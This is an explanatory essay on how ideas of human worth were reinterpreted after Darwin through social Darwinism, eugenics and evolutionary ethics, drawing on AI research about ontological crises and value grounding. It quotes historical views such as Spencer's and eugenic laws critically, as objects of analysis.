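# Social Darwinism, eugenics and human worth: how values were reinterpreted after Darwin, and what corrected them

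## When the reason for a value disappears: the basic ideas

In the decades after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, people applied ideas about struggle, selection and heredity to human society in several ways, including social Darwinism and eugenics. Social Darwinism is a label, used almost only by critics, for the view that society ought to follow struggle and selection. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children. Both drew on ideas older than Darwin's book, and most scholars hold that neither follows from it. By the mid-1930s, many American states, Nazi Germany and several Scandinavian countries had laws under which doctors sterilized people whom officials judged hereditarily unfit.

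Before Darwin, many people in Europe and America believed that human beings had worth because God had made them deliberately, for a purpose, and apart from the other animals. Darwin explained how living things could come to look designed without anyone designing them. People who had based human worth on design now had to find another reason for it, keep the value without a reason, or give it up. Some looked for a new reason in biology and tied human worth to fitness, struggle or heredity.

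### Natural selection, fitness and descent

Individuals of the same species differ from one another. Some of these differences are inherited, and some of the inherited ones affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Those that lead to more offspring become more common from one generation to the next. Darwin called this process natural selection, although no one chooses which differences spread.

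A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half the beetles in a population are green and half are brown, and they live on brown soil, where birds spot the green ones more easily. Suppose also that beetles always have offspring of their own color, and that a brown beetle leaves, on average, 10 percent more surviving offspring than a green one. The ratio of brown to green then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. After 25 generations it is 1.1^25, or about 10.8 to 1, so more than nine in ten beetles are brown.

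Fitness, in biology, is expected reproductive success in a given environment. The word "expected" excludes luck, so a brown beetle that happens to be crushed by a boot is not thereby less fit than its green neighbor. Fitness also depends on the environment. If moss covers the soil, the green beetles become fitter than the brown ones, even though the beetles themselves have not changed. Nor is fitness a judgement of merit. In a hospital, bacteria that resist antibiotics are fitter than bacteria that do not, but no more admirable. Much later confusion came from the phrase "survival of the fittest," which the English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined and Darwin later adopted. The phrase sounds like praise because "fit" in everyday English means healthy, able or suitable.

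Common descent is the separate claim that living species descend, with modification, from one or a few ancestors, much as cousins descend from shared grandparents. Their relationships form a branching tree with no species at the top. Chimpanzees are relatives of humans, not an earlier stage of them, though many of Darwin's readers continued to picture species as rungs on a ladder.

Darwin had no sound theory of how heredity works, and he knew that this was a weakness. Most naturalists of the time assumed that offspring blend the traits of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending would dilute a useful new trait that appeared in a single individual. That individual's children would have half the advantage, its grandchildren a quarter, and after ten generations less than a thousandth would be left for selection to act on. The following year Darwin proposed,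 incorrectly, that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs.

One view that filled the gap was Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. This is the mistaken idea that traits acquired during life pass to offspring, so that a blacksmith's children would be born with the makings of stronger arms. Spencer relied on it when he argued that struggle pushed people to improve themselves and that their children inherited the improvement. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas led him to a different account, in which hereditary factors pass on intact, so a trait can vanish in one generation and return in the next. He published in 1866, but biologists did not take up his work until 1900.

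The choice between these views had political consequences. If parents pass on acquired traits, schooling, good food and hard work can improve a population's heredity. Otherwise, the only way to change it is to change who has children.

### When a picture of the world changes

Research on artificial intelligence offers a precise vocabulary for what happened to values after Darwin. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties in its picture of the world. The agent is in an ontological crisis when that picture changes and no longer contains the things its values refer to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms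 are not fundamental and may not appear at all, it can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy its goal, even though the world and the wording of the goal are the same.

De Blanc proposed a mathematical procedure for translating goals from an old ontology into a new one, and remarked that people go through such crises too. The entry on the subject on the online forum LessWrong describes a believer who loses faith in God, finds that motives and goals built on that faith have become obsolete or even meaningless, and has to rebuild their preferences to suit the new view of the world.

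In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argued that human values are exposed to this because of the kind of thing people value. People mostly care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, houses and the happiness of other people. They also want these things to be real. A parent, for example, wants a child to be happy, not just to look happy. But an inference can be wrong about what exists. Wentworth's example was a person who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants the ghosts really to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what a well-meaning helper should do.

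A change of ontology therefore damages some values more than others. "Tree" names a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and Wentworth argued that even an observer with radically different concepts could recognize it, so a value that concerns trees will survive most revolutions in science. A value that concerns ghosts may be lost in the first such revolution, because "ghost" very probably names nothing.

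### A value and its ground

A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out an obvious weakness in the ghost example. Someone can want ghosts to be happy *if there are any*, learn that there are none, and carry on as before. Abram Demski conceded the point and changed the example. Demski had written about related problems; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2021 Newsletter* (2021) mentions a piece that separates several versions of the problem of "pointing at" human values. In the new example, a person believes that the ancestors are still around to be happy or sad, and justifies almost everything by the need to make them happy. Demski later added that this belief might justify such things as honesty, diligence and not murdering one's relatives. Then the person stops believing in the ancestors.

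A value is distinct from its ground, meaning the reason someone gives for holding it. Here, honesty is the value and the ancestors' approval is the ground. Honesty still makes sense in a world without ancestral spirits, because there are still people to tell the truth to, but the question "why be honest?" has lost its answer. This is a milder loss than the one de Blanc's agent suffers, whose goal itself no longer makes sense, and it is closer to what Darwin's readers faced. After 1859, the picture of the world still included human beings, but no longer a purpose they were designed for.

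Demski listed four things that the former believer might be tempted to do:

- *Drop* the values that the ancestors justified, and pursue only the few that never depended on them.
- *Keep* all the same values, but no longer on the basis of ancestor worship.
- *Abstract*: keep the values and the old formula too, but take "making the ancestors happy" in a looser sense that does not need the ancestors to exist.
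- *Revise*: keep most of the values, but change those that ancestor worship had distorted.

Dropping the value is the quickest response, but it is often a mistake in reasoning, because a person who loses one reason for honesty still has others, such as the harm lies do to living people. Keeping the value without a new reason preserves the person's conduct, at least for a while, but leaves them with no answer for a child who asks why and little guidance in cases the old rules did not foresee.

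Abstracting a value is also dangerous, because the looser wording can be interpreted in many ways. "Honoring the ancestors" might come to mean keeping the promises made to them, or it might come to mean continuing their bloodline. People who interpret it the second way could easily start ranking families by how many descendants they produce, which was no part of the original wish to please one's grandparents.

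Revising seems the wisest choice, but it is also the hardest. Demski distinguishes places where ancestor worship was warping the person's view of what is valuable from places where it was only a pleasant justification for what the person valued anyway. The two are hard to tell apart while the person still believes, because the behavior is the same in both cases. Suppose a woman burns incense every evening and says that it is for her ancestors. If she loses her belief but goes on burning incense, because she likes the smell or because her family has always done it, then the belief explained less of her behavior than she thought. If she stops at once, it explained a good deal.

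A skeptic can reply that almost nobody is like the person in the example. Most people protect their families because they love them, even if they tell others it is because of ghosts, so losing the stated reason changes very little. Demski took seriously a related objection, that there is no great problem if a person is already disposed to respond sensibly to the news. The case is harder when the person expects to find something to believe and do afterwards but does not trust that it would be good. Such a person wants time, better reasoning and perhaps help before settling on new values. The disagreement is therefore about how many of a person's values really depend on the lost belief, and whether a first reaction to losing it deserves any trust.

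### Reinterpretation, rationalization and drift

Reinterpreting a value means restating what it applies to, or why it holds, after beliefs about the world change. Keeping, abstracting and revising a value are all forms of reinterpretation. Dropping it is the extreme case, where nothing remains to restate.

Rationalization, which means adopting a theory's language to defend a conclusion already held for other reasons, can look identical from the outside. The English clergyman Thomas Malthus suggested in 1798 that charity could make social problems worse. Someone who opposed poor relief on Malthus's authority in the 1850s, and on the authority of natural selection in the 1870s, had the same politics in new vocabulary. The test is whether the conclusion would have changed if the science had come out differently. Historians cannot run that test on people from the past, but they can check whether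 the conclusion came before the theory and whether the writer also accepted the theory's unwelcome implications.

Drift is a reinterpretation that ends in conclusions the holder's earlier values would have condemned. The former ancestor-worshipper has drifted if they began as a dutiful grandchild and end up despising a childless aunt for letting the bloodline down. Because the standard is the person's own earlier values, drift can also be a change for the better, as when a cruel person drifts towards kindness. To show that drift was a disaster, one must also argue that the earlier values were worth keeping.

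### Social Darwinism, evolutionary ethics and eugenics

Writers often conflate three doctrines from this period, Social Darwinism, eugenics and evolutionary ethics. Evolutionary ethics is the attempt to derive or justify moral standards from facts about evolution. An example of each doctrine shows how much they can differ.

In an 1889 essay, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie argued that economic competition is sometimes hard on the individual but best for the race, because it ensures the survival of the fittest. This kind of argument is usually called Social Darwinism. The biologist Julian Huxley looked for a moral standard in the general direction of evolution in his 1943 lecture *Evolutionary Ethics*. An example of eugenics is the 1907 Indiana law that authorized the compulsory sterilization of certain inmates of state institutions.

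Carnegie trusted competition to produce good results if people let it run, whereas Indiana's legislators had the state intervene in heredity. Huxley was asking what makes one outcome better than another, a question that a legislator can ignore. Eugenics requires only the belief that children take after their parents, not a theory of evolution. Plato recommended that rulers arrange the breeding of citizens more than two thousand years before Darwin.

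The same person could hold more than one of these doctrines. Huxley supported eugenics as well, and *Social Darwinism* (O'Connell and Ruse, 2021), a philosophical history of the idea, discusses him alongside Carnegie. It also includes Adolf Hitler, but calls him hardly a regular Social Darwinian because he did not believe in evolution. A person could evidently glorify struggle without accepting the theory that supposedly justified it, which is one reason historians still argue over what the label covers.

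### What to expect when a ground is lost

De Blanc suggested that builders of artificial agents should find out how people reinterpret their values in new ontologies. Demski distinguished how people actually deal with such a loss from how they would, on reflection, endorse dealing with it. The decades after 1859 are evidence mainly about the former.

There are grounds for optimism. Another participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post thought it far too skeptical to suppose that hardly anything people care about fits into a more accurate view of the world. People can want a table without tables being part of fundamental physics. Similarly, people who cared about their neighbors before reading Darwin could go on caring about them afterwards, and a great many did. The pessimistic view is that when a value loses its justification, people will replace that justification with the new theory's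 most prestigious terms or with whatever suits those restating the value. On that view, "fitness" was a likely candidate from the start. The history is needed to judge whether reinterpretation by itself tends to preserve what mattered in the old values, or does so only when something else constrains it.

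## What Darwin's theory took from the case for human worth

Educated Europeans of the 1850s had several arguments for the special worth of human beings, and Darwin's theory damaged some of them more than others. *Prospects for Human Dignity after Darwin*, a book chapter on the subject, finds two interwoven threads in the idea of dignity that came down from classical paganism and Christianity. One is that humans differ from other animals, particularly in their power of reason. The other is that they have a special relationship to the divine. British writers of the early nineteenth century joined both to an argument from nature, and the whole case ran roughly like this:

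1. Living things show signs of design, so someone designed them.
2. The designer, God, made human beings in his own image.
3. Humans alone have a rational soul, which differs in kind from the mind of any animal.
4. Whoever bears God's image or has a rational soul has a worth that other creatures lack.

The best-known version of the design argument was *Natural Theology* (1802), by the clergyman William Paley. Paley wrote that someone who finds a watch on a heath will infer a watchmaker, because its parts fit together for a purpose and would not serve it if arranged differently. He argued that an eye is at least as well made for seeing as a telescope, so it had a maker too. Darwin read Paley as a student at Cambridge and found this convincing. But a beetle's eye is as good evidence of a designer as a human eye, so the argument could not show that humans had special worth. For that, Paley's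 readers needed the Book of Genesis, in which God makes man and woman in his image and later forbids murder for that reason.

The claim about the soul also had philosophical support. René Descartes argued in 1637 that animals are machines without reason, because even the dullest people can arrange words to express their thoughts and no animal can.

Natural selection removed the reason to infer a designer from organs such as the eye. If a patch of light-sensitive skin helps an animal a little, and each slight improvement helps a little more, an eye can develop over many generations without anyone intending it. God might still exist, but the eye is no longer evidence that he does, and Darwin wrote in his autobiography that Paley's old argument from design had failed.

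Common descent weakened the claim about the soul. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin granted that the gap between human and animal minds was immense. He imagined an ape that could plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but would have to admit that making a stone into a tool was beyond it. But he argued that the difference was one of degree and not of kind. Memory, curiosity, imitation and some reasoning appear in other animals, and in a gradual series from an apelike ancestor to modern people there is no point at which the word "man" first applies. Darwin answered those who insisted that self-consciousness must arrive all at once by asking at what age an infant acquires it.

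By the late 1870s most naturalists believed that species had evolved, but many doubted that natural selection was the main cause and could still think that evolution had a purpose. The belief that humans bear God's image was compatible with both common descent and natural selection, since God might have produced that image by way of apes. But the belief had lost its support from zoology and now depended on scripture and faith. Darwin's biology neither supports nor refutes the premise that God's image or a rational soul confers worth, because that premise is a moral claim.

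### From lost support to lost belief

In *Created from Animals* (1990), the American philosopher James Rachels argued that Darwinism undermines the traditional doctrine of human dignity, which holds that human life is sacred, or at least has an importance that animal life lacks. He conceded that evolution does not contradict the doctrine, because where a species came from does not entail anything about how to treat its members. But the doctrine had rested on the beliefs that humans are made in the image of God and that they alone are rational. Rachels argued that Darwinism leaves no good reason to believe the first, because it explains apparent design without purpose, and a God who merely set the laws of nature running is too remote to have made anyone in his image. It also makes the second improbable, since any valuable capacity in humans is likely to exist to some degree in other animals.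 Because he saw no better support for the doctrine, he concluded that a reasonable person should give it up.

Rachels proposed what he called moral individualism, the view that how we may treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics and not on the group it belongs to. If it is wrong to torture a man because torture hurts, it is wrong to torture a rabbit for the same reason. Rachels did not infer that people may treat one another worse, and the main practical effect of his view would be better treatment for animals. But the view poses a risk to human beings with very limited mental capacities, whom the old doctrine protected simply because they were human.

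The failure of some reasons for a belief justifies giving it up only if there are no others. In the case of honesty, there were other reasons after the loss of the ancestors. Even if there are none, a reasonable person would suspend judgement rather than conclude that the doctrine is false. Rachels's critics have looked for reasons for the doctrine that Darwin's theory does not undermine. Lemos (2003), in *Rachels on Darwinism and theism*, objected that Rachels had not considered all the options well enough. Dixon (2007), in *Darwinism and Human Dignity*, argued against Rachels that Darwin's own account of conscience gives humans a distinct dignity, though one that obliges them to recognize the moral importance of other creatures.

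Some survey evidence bears on how people respond when they lose a reason to believe in human worth, which logic alone cannot settle. Evans (2016), in *When human rights become wrongs*, asked more than 3,500 American adults how far they agreed with three definitions of a human being: a creature made in God's image, a possessor of capacities such as rationality, or an organism marked out by its DNA. The more strongly people agreed with the biological definition, the less likely they were to see humans as special or as all of equal value. Those who agreed with it more strongly were also less willing to risk soldiers' lives to stop a genocide abroad, and more willing to accept buying kidneys from poor people and taking blood from prisoners without consent.

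A larger body of data suggests the opposite. In *Bigotry and the human-animal divide* (2022), Syropoulos, Lifshin and colleagues used representative surveys of 60,703 people and online samples of another 2,846, covering 45 countries. People who did not believe that humans had developed from other animals tended to be more prejudiced. According to UMass Amherst's *Disbelief in Human Evolution Linked to Greater Prejudice and Racism*, the pattern held after the researchers controlled for education, politics, religiosity and scientific knowledge. They had predicted this result on the theory that believing in shared ancestry encourages people to identify with humanity as a whole.

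Both findings can be true because the questions were different. Someone can believe that humans descend from apes without believing that DNA is all there is to being human. Neither study shows causation, as Evans acknowledged, and modern respondents grew up with an idea that shocked Darwin's first readers. But the second result makes it hard to argue that belief in animal ancestry, by itself, leads people to value one another less.

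### Guided evolution, an exempt mind and Kantian dignity

One reply at the time came from Asa Gray, a Harvard botanist and devout Presbyterian who was Darwin's leading defender in the United States. In 1860 Gray pointed out that natural selection only sorts variations and that nobody knew what produced them. He suggested that God had led variation along beneficial lines, so that selection worked on material God had already chosen.

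In 1868 Darwin answered by comparing selection to a builder who makes a house from stones that have fallen off a cliff, picking the ones that happen to fit. The shape of each stone has natural causes, but Darwin thought it would be odd to say that God shaped the stones for the sake of the house. He also asked whether a God who guided variation had made dogs vary so that men could breed a ferocious kind for bull-baiting. Darwin's reply shows that selection does not need guided variation, but not that variation is unguided. A believer can no longer offer the eye as proof to someone who doubts, but one who has other reasons for faith can still hold a view like Gray's. Church Life Journal's *Does Darwinian Evolution Naturally Petrify the Image of God*, for example, follows Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, in holding that the world is the product of long evolution and comes, at the deepest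 level, from divine reason. On this view, humans are the only animals that bear God's image.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, instead argued in 1869 and 1870 that selection could not have produced the human mind. He observed that the people Victorians called savages had brains nearly as large as those of European philosophers, yet in his opinion their way of life required little more intelligence than an ape's. Since selection cannot build an organ before it is useful, he concluded that some higher intelligence must have directed human development, much as a breeder directs the development of cattle. Darwin was dismayed, and wrote that he hoped Wallace had not murdered their common child, the theory of natural selection.

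Wallace was right about the brains but underestimated what the way of life required. Hunting and gathering demand a detailed memory for places, animals and plants, and living in any human society demands language and a good understanding of what other people are doing and why. Darwin also answered, in *The Descent of Man*, that powers such as abstraction may be incidental results of other advanced faculties, which themselves owe much to the long use of language. A brain that evolved for talking and planning could also be capable of algebra, even though algebra never helped our ancestors survive.

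The third reply had been available since 1785, when Immanuel Kant wrote that whatever has a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while a being with dignity is above all price. Kant attributed dignity to beings who can act on moral principles that they recognize by their own reason. His argument does not depend on how they got this ability, so it would be no weaker if Paley was wrong that eyes were designed.

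Rachels's point about differences of degree applies here too, but a Kantian can answer that gradual change may still lead to a threshold, as when water warms one degree at a time and then boils. The greater difficulty is that some human beings, including infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, fall below any such threshold. Kantians have tried to include them by appealing to what an infant will become or to the sort of creature a human being normally is, but this bases their worth on something other than the individual's own reason. The weakness is serious because, as Evans notes, the eugenics movements also started from a list of valued capacities and valued people less when they had fewer of them.

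### Evolution and the moral sense

All these replies assume that people can trust their judgement about what has worth, an assumption that Darwin's account of conscience called into question. Fieser (2001) explains in *Evolution and Ethics* that moral philosophers of Darwin's day disagreed over whether a special rational faculty reveals unchanging moral laws or whether people arrive at moral standards by studying human psychology and behavior. Darwin took the second view and offered a natural history of the moral sense.

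*The Descent of Man* explains the origin of the moral sense in four stages. Social animals have instincts that make them enjoy company, feel some sympathy and help members of their own group. Once such an animal is intelligent enough to remember and compare its past actions, it will feel dissatisfied whenever it has followed a brief, strong impulse instead of a lasting social one. With language, the group can express its wishes, and public opinion begins to guide conduct. Habit then strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the group's wishes.

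Darwin illustrated remorse with the swallow, which often abandons its young in late autumn because the urge to migrate overpowers the urge to feed them. He thought that if the mother could picture her starving nestlings once she had reached the south and the urge to travel had passed, she would feel agonizing remorse. Hunger, anger and greed also pass and are hard to recall vividly, but the wish to be well thought of by one's companions is always there.

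Selection could favor such feelings even when they did little for the individual. *Evolutionary biology and beliefs* recounts Darwin's view that a high standard of morality gave a man and his children little or no advantage over others in their tribe, but gave the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. Darwin was mainly explaining how people came to have a moral standard, while Herbert Spencer went further and looked to evolution for the standard itself.

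The trouble is that Darwin did not believe every intelligent social animal would acquire the same conscience. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers," mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. The bees would have a real conscience and would consider these killings their duty.

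Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer and campaigner for women's rights, replied the same year in an essay called "Darwinism in Morals." Cobbe believed that the basic truths of morality are necessary and universal and that people know them by intuition. If Darwin was right, she argued, the human sense of duty was a product of circumstances and had no more authority than the bees'. She predicted that the triumph of such doctrines would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind."

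In the second edition of his book, in 1874, Darwin answered that the instincts of bees serve the good of their community, and said he hoped few people held their belief in virtue so weakly. This was a fair reply to Cobbe's prediction that people would drop the value once they lost its ground. Darwin expected them to keep it, and as far as anyone can tell, he was right about most of his readers. He did not really answer the other half of her objection, whether a conscience with this history deserves obedience.

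The philosopher Sharon Street restated that half more precisely in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argues against realists, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. She starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, and asks realists how that influence relates to the moral truth.

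If people who believe in independent moral truths say that evolution shaped our values without any relation to those truths, then our values could match them only by luck. If they say instead that selection favored ancestors who perceived moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and there is a simpler explanation. People who felt strongly that they should look after their children left more descendants because more of their children survived. This would be so even if there were no independent moral truth for the feeling to match.

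Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing, rather than that nothing matters. On her view, evolution could not have led us away from an independent standard, because there is none. This rescues our moral knowledge, but it also implies something Cobbe would have rejected, that creatures with the attitudes of Darwin's bees could be right, by their own standards, to kill their brothers.

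David Enoch, a realist, offered one of the main replies in 2010. If survival is at least somewhat good, then selection, by pushing creatures towards attitudes that help them survive, also pushes them, roughly, towards attitudes that favor something good. The match between human values and the moral truth is then no miracle, even though selection didn't favor those values for being true. Street regards this as begging the question, because it assumes a value judgement of the kind under suspicion. Enoch's defenders can say that people are in the same position with their senses, since no one can check the reliability of eyesight without using it. The comparison helps only partly, because predictions based on eyesight can fail, as when a man misjudges the position of a wall and walks into it. It is much less clear what kind of failure would show a community that its values were mistaken.

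### Common descent, race and slavery

Darwin's theory strengthened the case for equal human worth in one respect. Mid-nineteenth-century anthropologists were divided between monogenists, who believed all human races had a single origin, and polygenists, who believed they had several and were perhaps separate species. Samuel Morton and Louis Agassiz gave polygenism scientific prestige in the United States, and some defenders of slavery used it, though many slaveholders preferred the biblical account that all people descended from Adam and Eve.

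Darwin attacked the polygenists' evidence in *The Descent of Man*. Experts had counted anything from one human species or race to sixty-three, which suggested to him that the races shade into one another without clear boundaries. He also argued that the races share so many trivial details of body and mind that separate stocks were very unlikely to have acquired them all independently. When he lived with three Fuegians on board the *Beagle*, he was constantly struck by how similar their minds were to his own. He said the same of a Black man he had once known well, probably John Edmonstone, a freed slave who taught him taxidermy in Edinburgh. He predicted that the dispute between polygenists and monogenists would "die a silent and unobserved death" once people accepted evolution.

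The belief that humanity is one family had depended on Genesis. Darwin's theory gave it a basis that did not require faith, and Darwin drew a moral from it. He argued that when small tribes unite into nations, people can see by reasoning that they should extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they have never met. After that, only an artificial barrier prevents them from extending it to people of every nation and race. Darwin also thought the standard of morality rose when sympathy reached disabled people, although in the same sentence he classed them among the "useless members of society."

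Adrian Desmond and James Moore argued in *Darwin's Sacred Cause* (2009) that moral conviction also influenced Darwin's science. Darwin came from a family of abolitionists. His grandfather Josiah Wedgwood had produced the medallion of a kneeling slave who asks, "Am I not a man and a brother?" Darwin saw slavery in Brazil, quarreled about it with the captain of the *Beagle*, and was thankful to leave the country. In the private notebooks where he worked out his theory in the late 1830s, he remarked that people do not like to consider the animals they have enslaved as their equals. Desmond and Moore proposed that belief in the brotherhood of man prepared him to see all life as one family, and that he kept human beings almost entirely out of the *Origin* because the subject was so controversial.

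Critics of the book accept that Darwin hated slavery but doubt that this explains his theory. He had ample scientific reasons to believe in common descent. The *Origin* opens with two of them, the distribution of animals in South America and the relation of living species there to extinct ones. Opposing slavery also didn't require a theory that related humans to apes, since most abolitionists based their belief in human brotherhood on the Bible. The evidence supports a more modest thesis, that Darwin's convictions made him receptive to the unity of humankind and gave him a reason to care about it. If so, a value he already held helped shape his view of the world, which then gave that value a new justification.

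Kinship was a weaker ground for human worth than it seemed, because relatives can be ranked. The German biologist Ernst Haeckel, an ardent evolutionist, divided humanity into about a dozen species and ranked them from lower to higher. Darwin also wrote of higher and lower races, and *The Descent of Man* has several pages on how some of them die out. He attributed this to new diseases, the loss of land to farming, changed habits and conquest, and wrote that when "civilised nations" meet "barbarians" the struggle is short. He compared the process to the disappearance of the fossil horse from South America, and reported that the Maori of New Zealand compared their own prospects to those of the native rat, which the European rat had almost exterminated. He treated these extinctions as a difficult problem in natural history, and in those pages he did not say whether anyone ought to prevent them.

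## How fitness became a standard of worth, and the arguments against it

Anyone who wants to rank human beings needs a standard, and after 1859 "fitness" looked like one that science had supplied. The reasoning that leads from Darwin's theory to a verdict on people's worth usually consists of four claims:

1. The fittest organisms tend to leave the most offspring.
2. Living things therefore progress from lower forms to higher ones.
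3. Higher forms are better, so people ought to promote this progress.
4. Helping the less fit to survive and have children holds progress back, so it does harm.

Only the opening claim belongs to biology, where it is close to a definition. The move from fitness to progress adds the premise that selection pushes life in one direction, upward. But selection adapts organisms to the conditions they live in, and sometimes a simpler body does better. The parasite *Sacculina*, a relative of the barnacles, hatches as a swimming larva with legs, but the adult, which lives on a crab, is little more than a reproductive sac and a mass of threads.

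Arguing from progress to goodness assumes that later or more complex things are more valuable. A guided missile is later and more complex than a club, but nobody thinks this makes it morally better.

To conclude that helping the poor does harm, one must also believe that relief leads them to have more children, that the children inherit whatever made their parents poor, and that the gain to future generations is worth the suffering of people alive now. Evidence can settle the claims about family size and heredity, but Darwin's theory does not answer the moral question of whether to let a sick laborer starve for the sake of people not yet born.

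Belief in progress was older than Darwin's theory. In *Evolutionary Ethics*, Michael Ruse (1999) described how Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, a physician and friend of industrialists, already believed in social and industrial progress and saw this belief confirmed by the history of life. Erasmus then used nature's example to argue for free trade. His argument was circular, because he had read his own belief in progress into nature.

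Charles Darwin was more careful, and the *Origin* contains no moral directives. But Ruse points out that by the third edition, in 1861, Darwin too was writing about progress, and that he proposed a mechanism for it, in which competing lines of organisms improve their adaptations against one another, as in an arms race. Foxes and hares may both become faster this way, but the progress is limited to their running ability.

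### Spencer's case against the poor laws

People associate this reasoning above all with Herbert Spencer, but his own argument was different and did not come from Darwin. In 1836, when he was about sixteen, Spencer wrote to a Bath magazine attacking the poor laws, which funded relief from local taxes. His best-known attack on them, in *Social Statics* (1851), appeared eight years before the *Origin*. Ruse traces his dislike of state action to the religious dissenters he grew up among, who saw the state as a tool of the established church and the aristocracy.

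Spencer's *Social Statics* treats happiness as the goal. It argues that people become happy by exercising their faculties, which requires freedom. Since everyone needs freedom, each person should have as much of it as is compatible with the same freedom for all others. Spencer called this the law of equal freedom, and held that the state's only duty is to protect the rights that follow from it. He considered a tax for poor relief unjust because it takes more of people's property than this duty requires, and he rejected state schools for the same reason.

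Spencer also argued from human nature. Life in society requires steady work, foresight and sympathy, which people had needed less in what he called the savage state. The mismatch makes them miserable, but misery forces them to exercise these capacities, which grow with use. He believed that this improvement accumulates over the generations, and in later works he relied on Lamarckian inheritance to explain how. Poor relief, in his view, removes the pressure and so postpones the painful adjustment. It also replaces the sympathy of neighbors with the work of clerks and tax collectors, so people exercise their sympathy less and it does not develop.

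In his most notorious passage, Spencer wrote that society is "constantly excreting its unhealthy, imbecile, slow, vacillating, faithless members," and compared this to predators removing sick animals from a herd. He admitted that leaving widows and orphans to struggle for life or death seems harsh, but he saw the highest beneficence in it when he considered the interests of humanity as a whole. This is an argument from selection, because it relies on people dying of hunger rather than improving themselves. It was not his main argument, however, since he went on to call the interference with adaptation a "still more injurious" effect of the poor laws.

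Spencer condemned careless almsgiving, which he said had made begging so profitable that a pitiful-looking baby was worth ninepence a day. But he approved of private charity that helped people to help themselves, including victims of accidents and fraud, people who had failed because they lacked knowledge they could not have obtained, and even spendthrifts who had learned their lesson. He granted that such help slows adaptation a little, but thought that in most cases the benefit of exercising sympathy outweighs this.

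This concession weakens his case, because if the growth of sympathy can outweigh the loss of pressure, then whether a form of relief does more harm than good depends on the facts, and Spencer had no measurements of either effect. His answer to poverty also made a widow's survival depend on whether she had generous neighbors.

Liberty Matters' *Spencer's Defense of the Poor* (2014) points to a passage in the same book where Spencer rebukes the "respectable citizen" who sits in an easy chair and condemns the bad habits of the poor. The companion piece, *Spencer on Poverty* (2014), rejects the popular picture of Spencer as a crude eugenicist but concedes that he is partly to blame for it. He was still harsh in *The Man Versus the State* (1884), where he complained that diligent citizens had to pay so that "good-for-nothings" might not suffer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's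 *Notes to Herbert Spencer*.

Much of Spencer's argument depended on Lamarckian inheritance. Anyone who rejected it but kept his conclusion had to rely on the cruelest part of his case, the argument from selection.

### Happiness in *The Data of Ethics*

Spencer set out his mature moral theory in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He held that conduct evolves, as bodies do, and becomes more ethical as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Its highest stage appears when people live close together without injuring one another. Spencer therefore thought that the most evolved person was a peaceful neighbor, and that the struggle for existence belonged to a stage humanity was leaving behind.

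He then asked why anyone should call conduct good because it promotes life, and answered that life is good only if it brings more agreeable feeling than disagreeable. He thought even pessimists accept this, since they condemn life for containing too much pain. He concluded that pleasure, for someone at some time, is part of any ultimate moral aim.

According to David Weinstein's *Herbert Spencer* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this made Spencer a liberal utilitarian, who judges conduct by its effect on happiness but gives individual rights a very strong role. When John Stuart Mill implied in print that Spencer opposed utilitarianism, Spencer wrote to him in 1863 to protest. He agreed that happiness was the ultimate end, but denied that people should aim at it directly. He thought moral science should work out from the laws of life which kinds of action must produce happiness,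 and that people should follow the resulting rules without calculating each time. Mill replied that he could not accept that any such rules were necessary or absolutely universal.

Spencer treated the rights to life and liberty as absolute, at least in theory. Such rights would rule out compulsory sterilization even if it improved the population's heredity. His theory also ruled out compulsory taxation for hospitals and schools. The principle of equal freedom thus limited what Spencer could conclude from evolution, protecting the poor from state coercion but leaving them without tax-funded help.

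### Sumner and Haeckel

William Graham Sumner, a Yale sociologist whom historians often treat as Spencer's American counterpart, did not share Spencer's faith in a perfect future. In *The Challenge of Facts*, an essay written in the 1880s, he argued that people must choose either liberty, inequality and the survival of the fittest, or equality, a lack of liberty and the survival of the unfittest. He thought poverty was humanity's original condition and people escaped it by working and saving. His most effective figure was the "Forgotten Man," who works, supports his family and has to pay for schemes that reformers design for someone else. This complaint is about fairness and does not depend on evolution.

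Ruse cites Ernst Haeckel as an example of German evolutionists who thought the real struggle was between groups and concluded that a nation should build up its military strength. But Haeckel also thought war did biological harm. In *The History of Creation*, a popular book first published in 1868 and later expanded, he complained that armies take the strongest young men and leave the weak at home to have families. Spencer wanted the state to leave selection to nature, but Haeckel praised the Spartan state for doing the selecting itself by killing sickly newborns.

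### Huxley's lecture of 1893

Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who had called himself Darwin's bulldog, made the most famous attack on evolutionary ethics. He was a friend of Spencer's and had shared much of his outlook in the 1860s, but by 1871 he was defending state education against people who wanted the government to leave it alone. In an 1888 essay, quoted in Gertrude Himmelfarb's *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* in The New Atlantis, he compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. He wrote that society has a moral purpose and that its members devote their best energies to limiting the struggle.

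In 1893 T. H. Huxley gave a lecture at Oxford called "Evolution and Ethics." He used the term "cosmic process" for the workings of nature as a whole, including the struggle for existence. He argued that cunning and ferocity had helped human ancestors win that struggle but became defects once people lived in organized societies. He concluded that moral progress means resisting the cosmic process at every step, so that the survivors are the ethically best and not merely the fittest.

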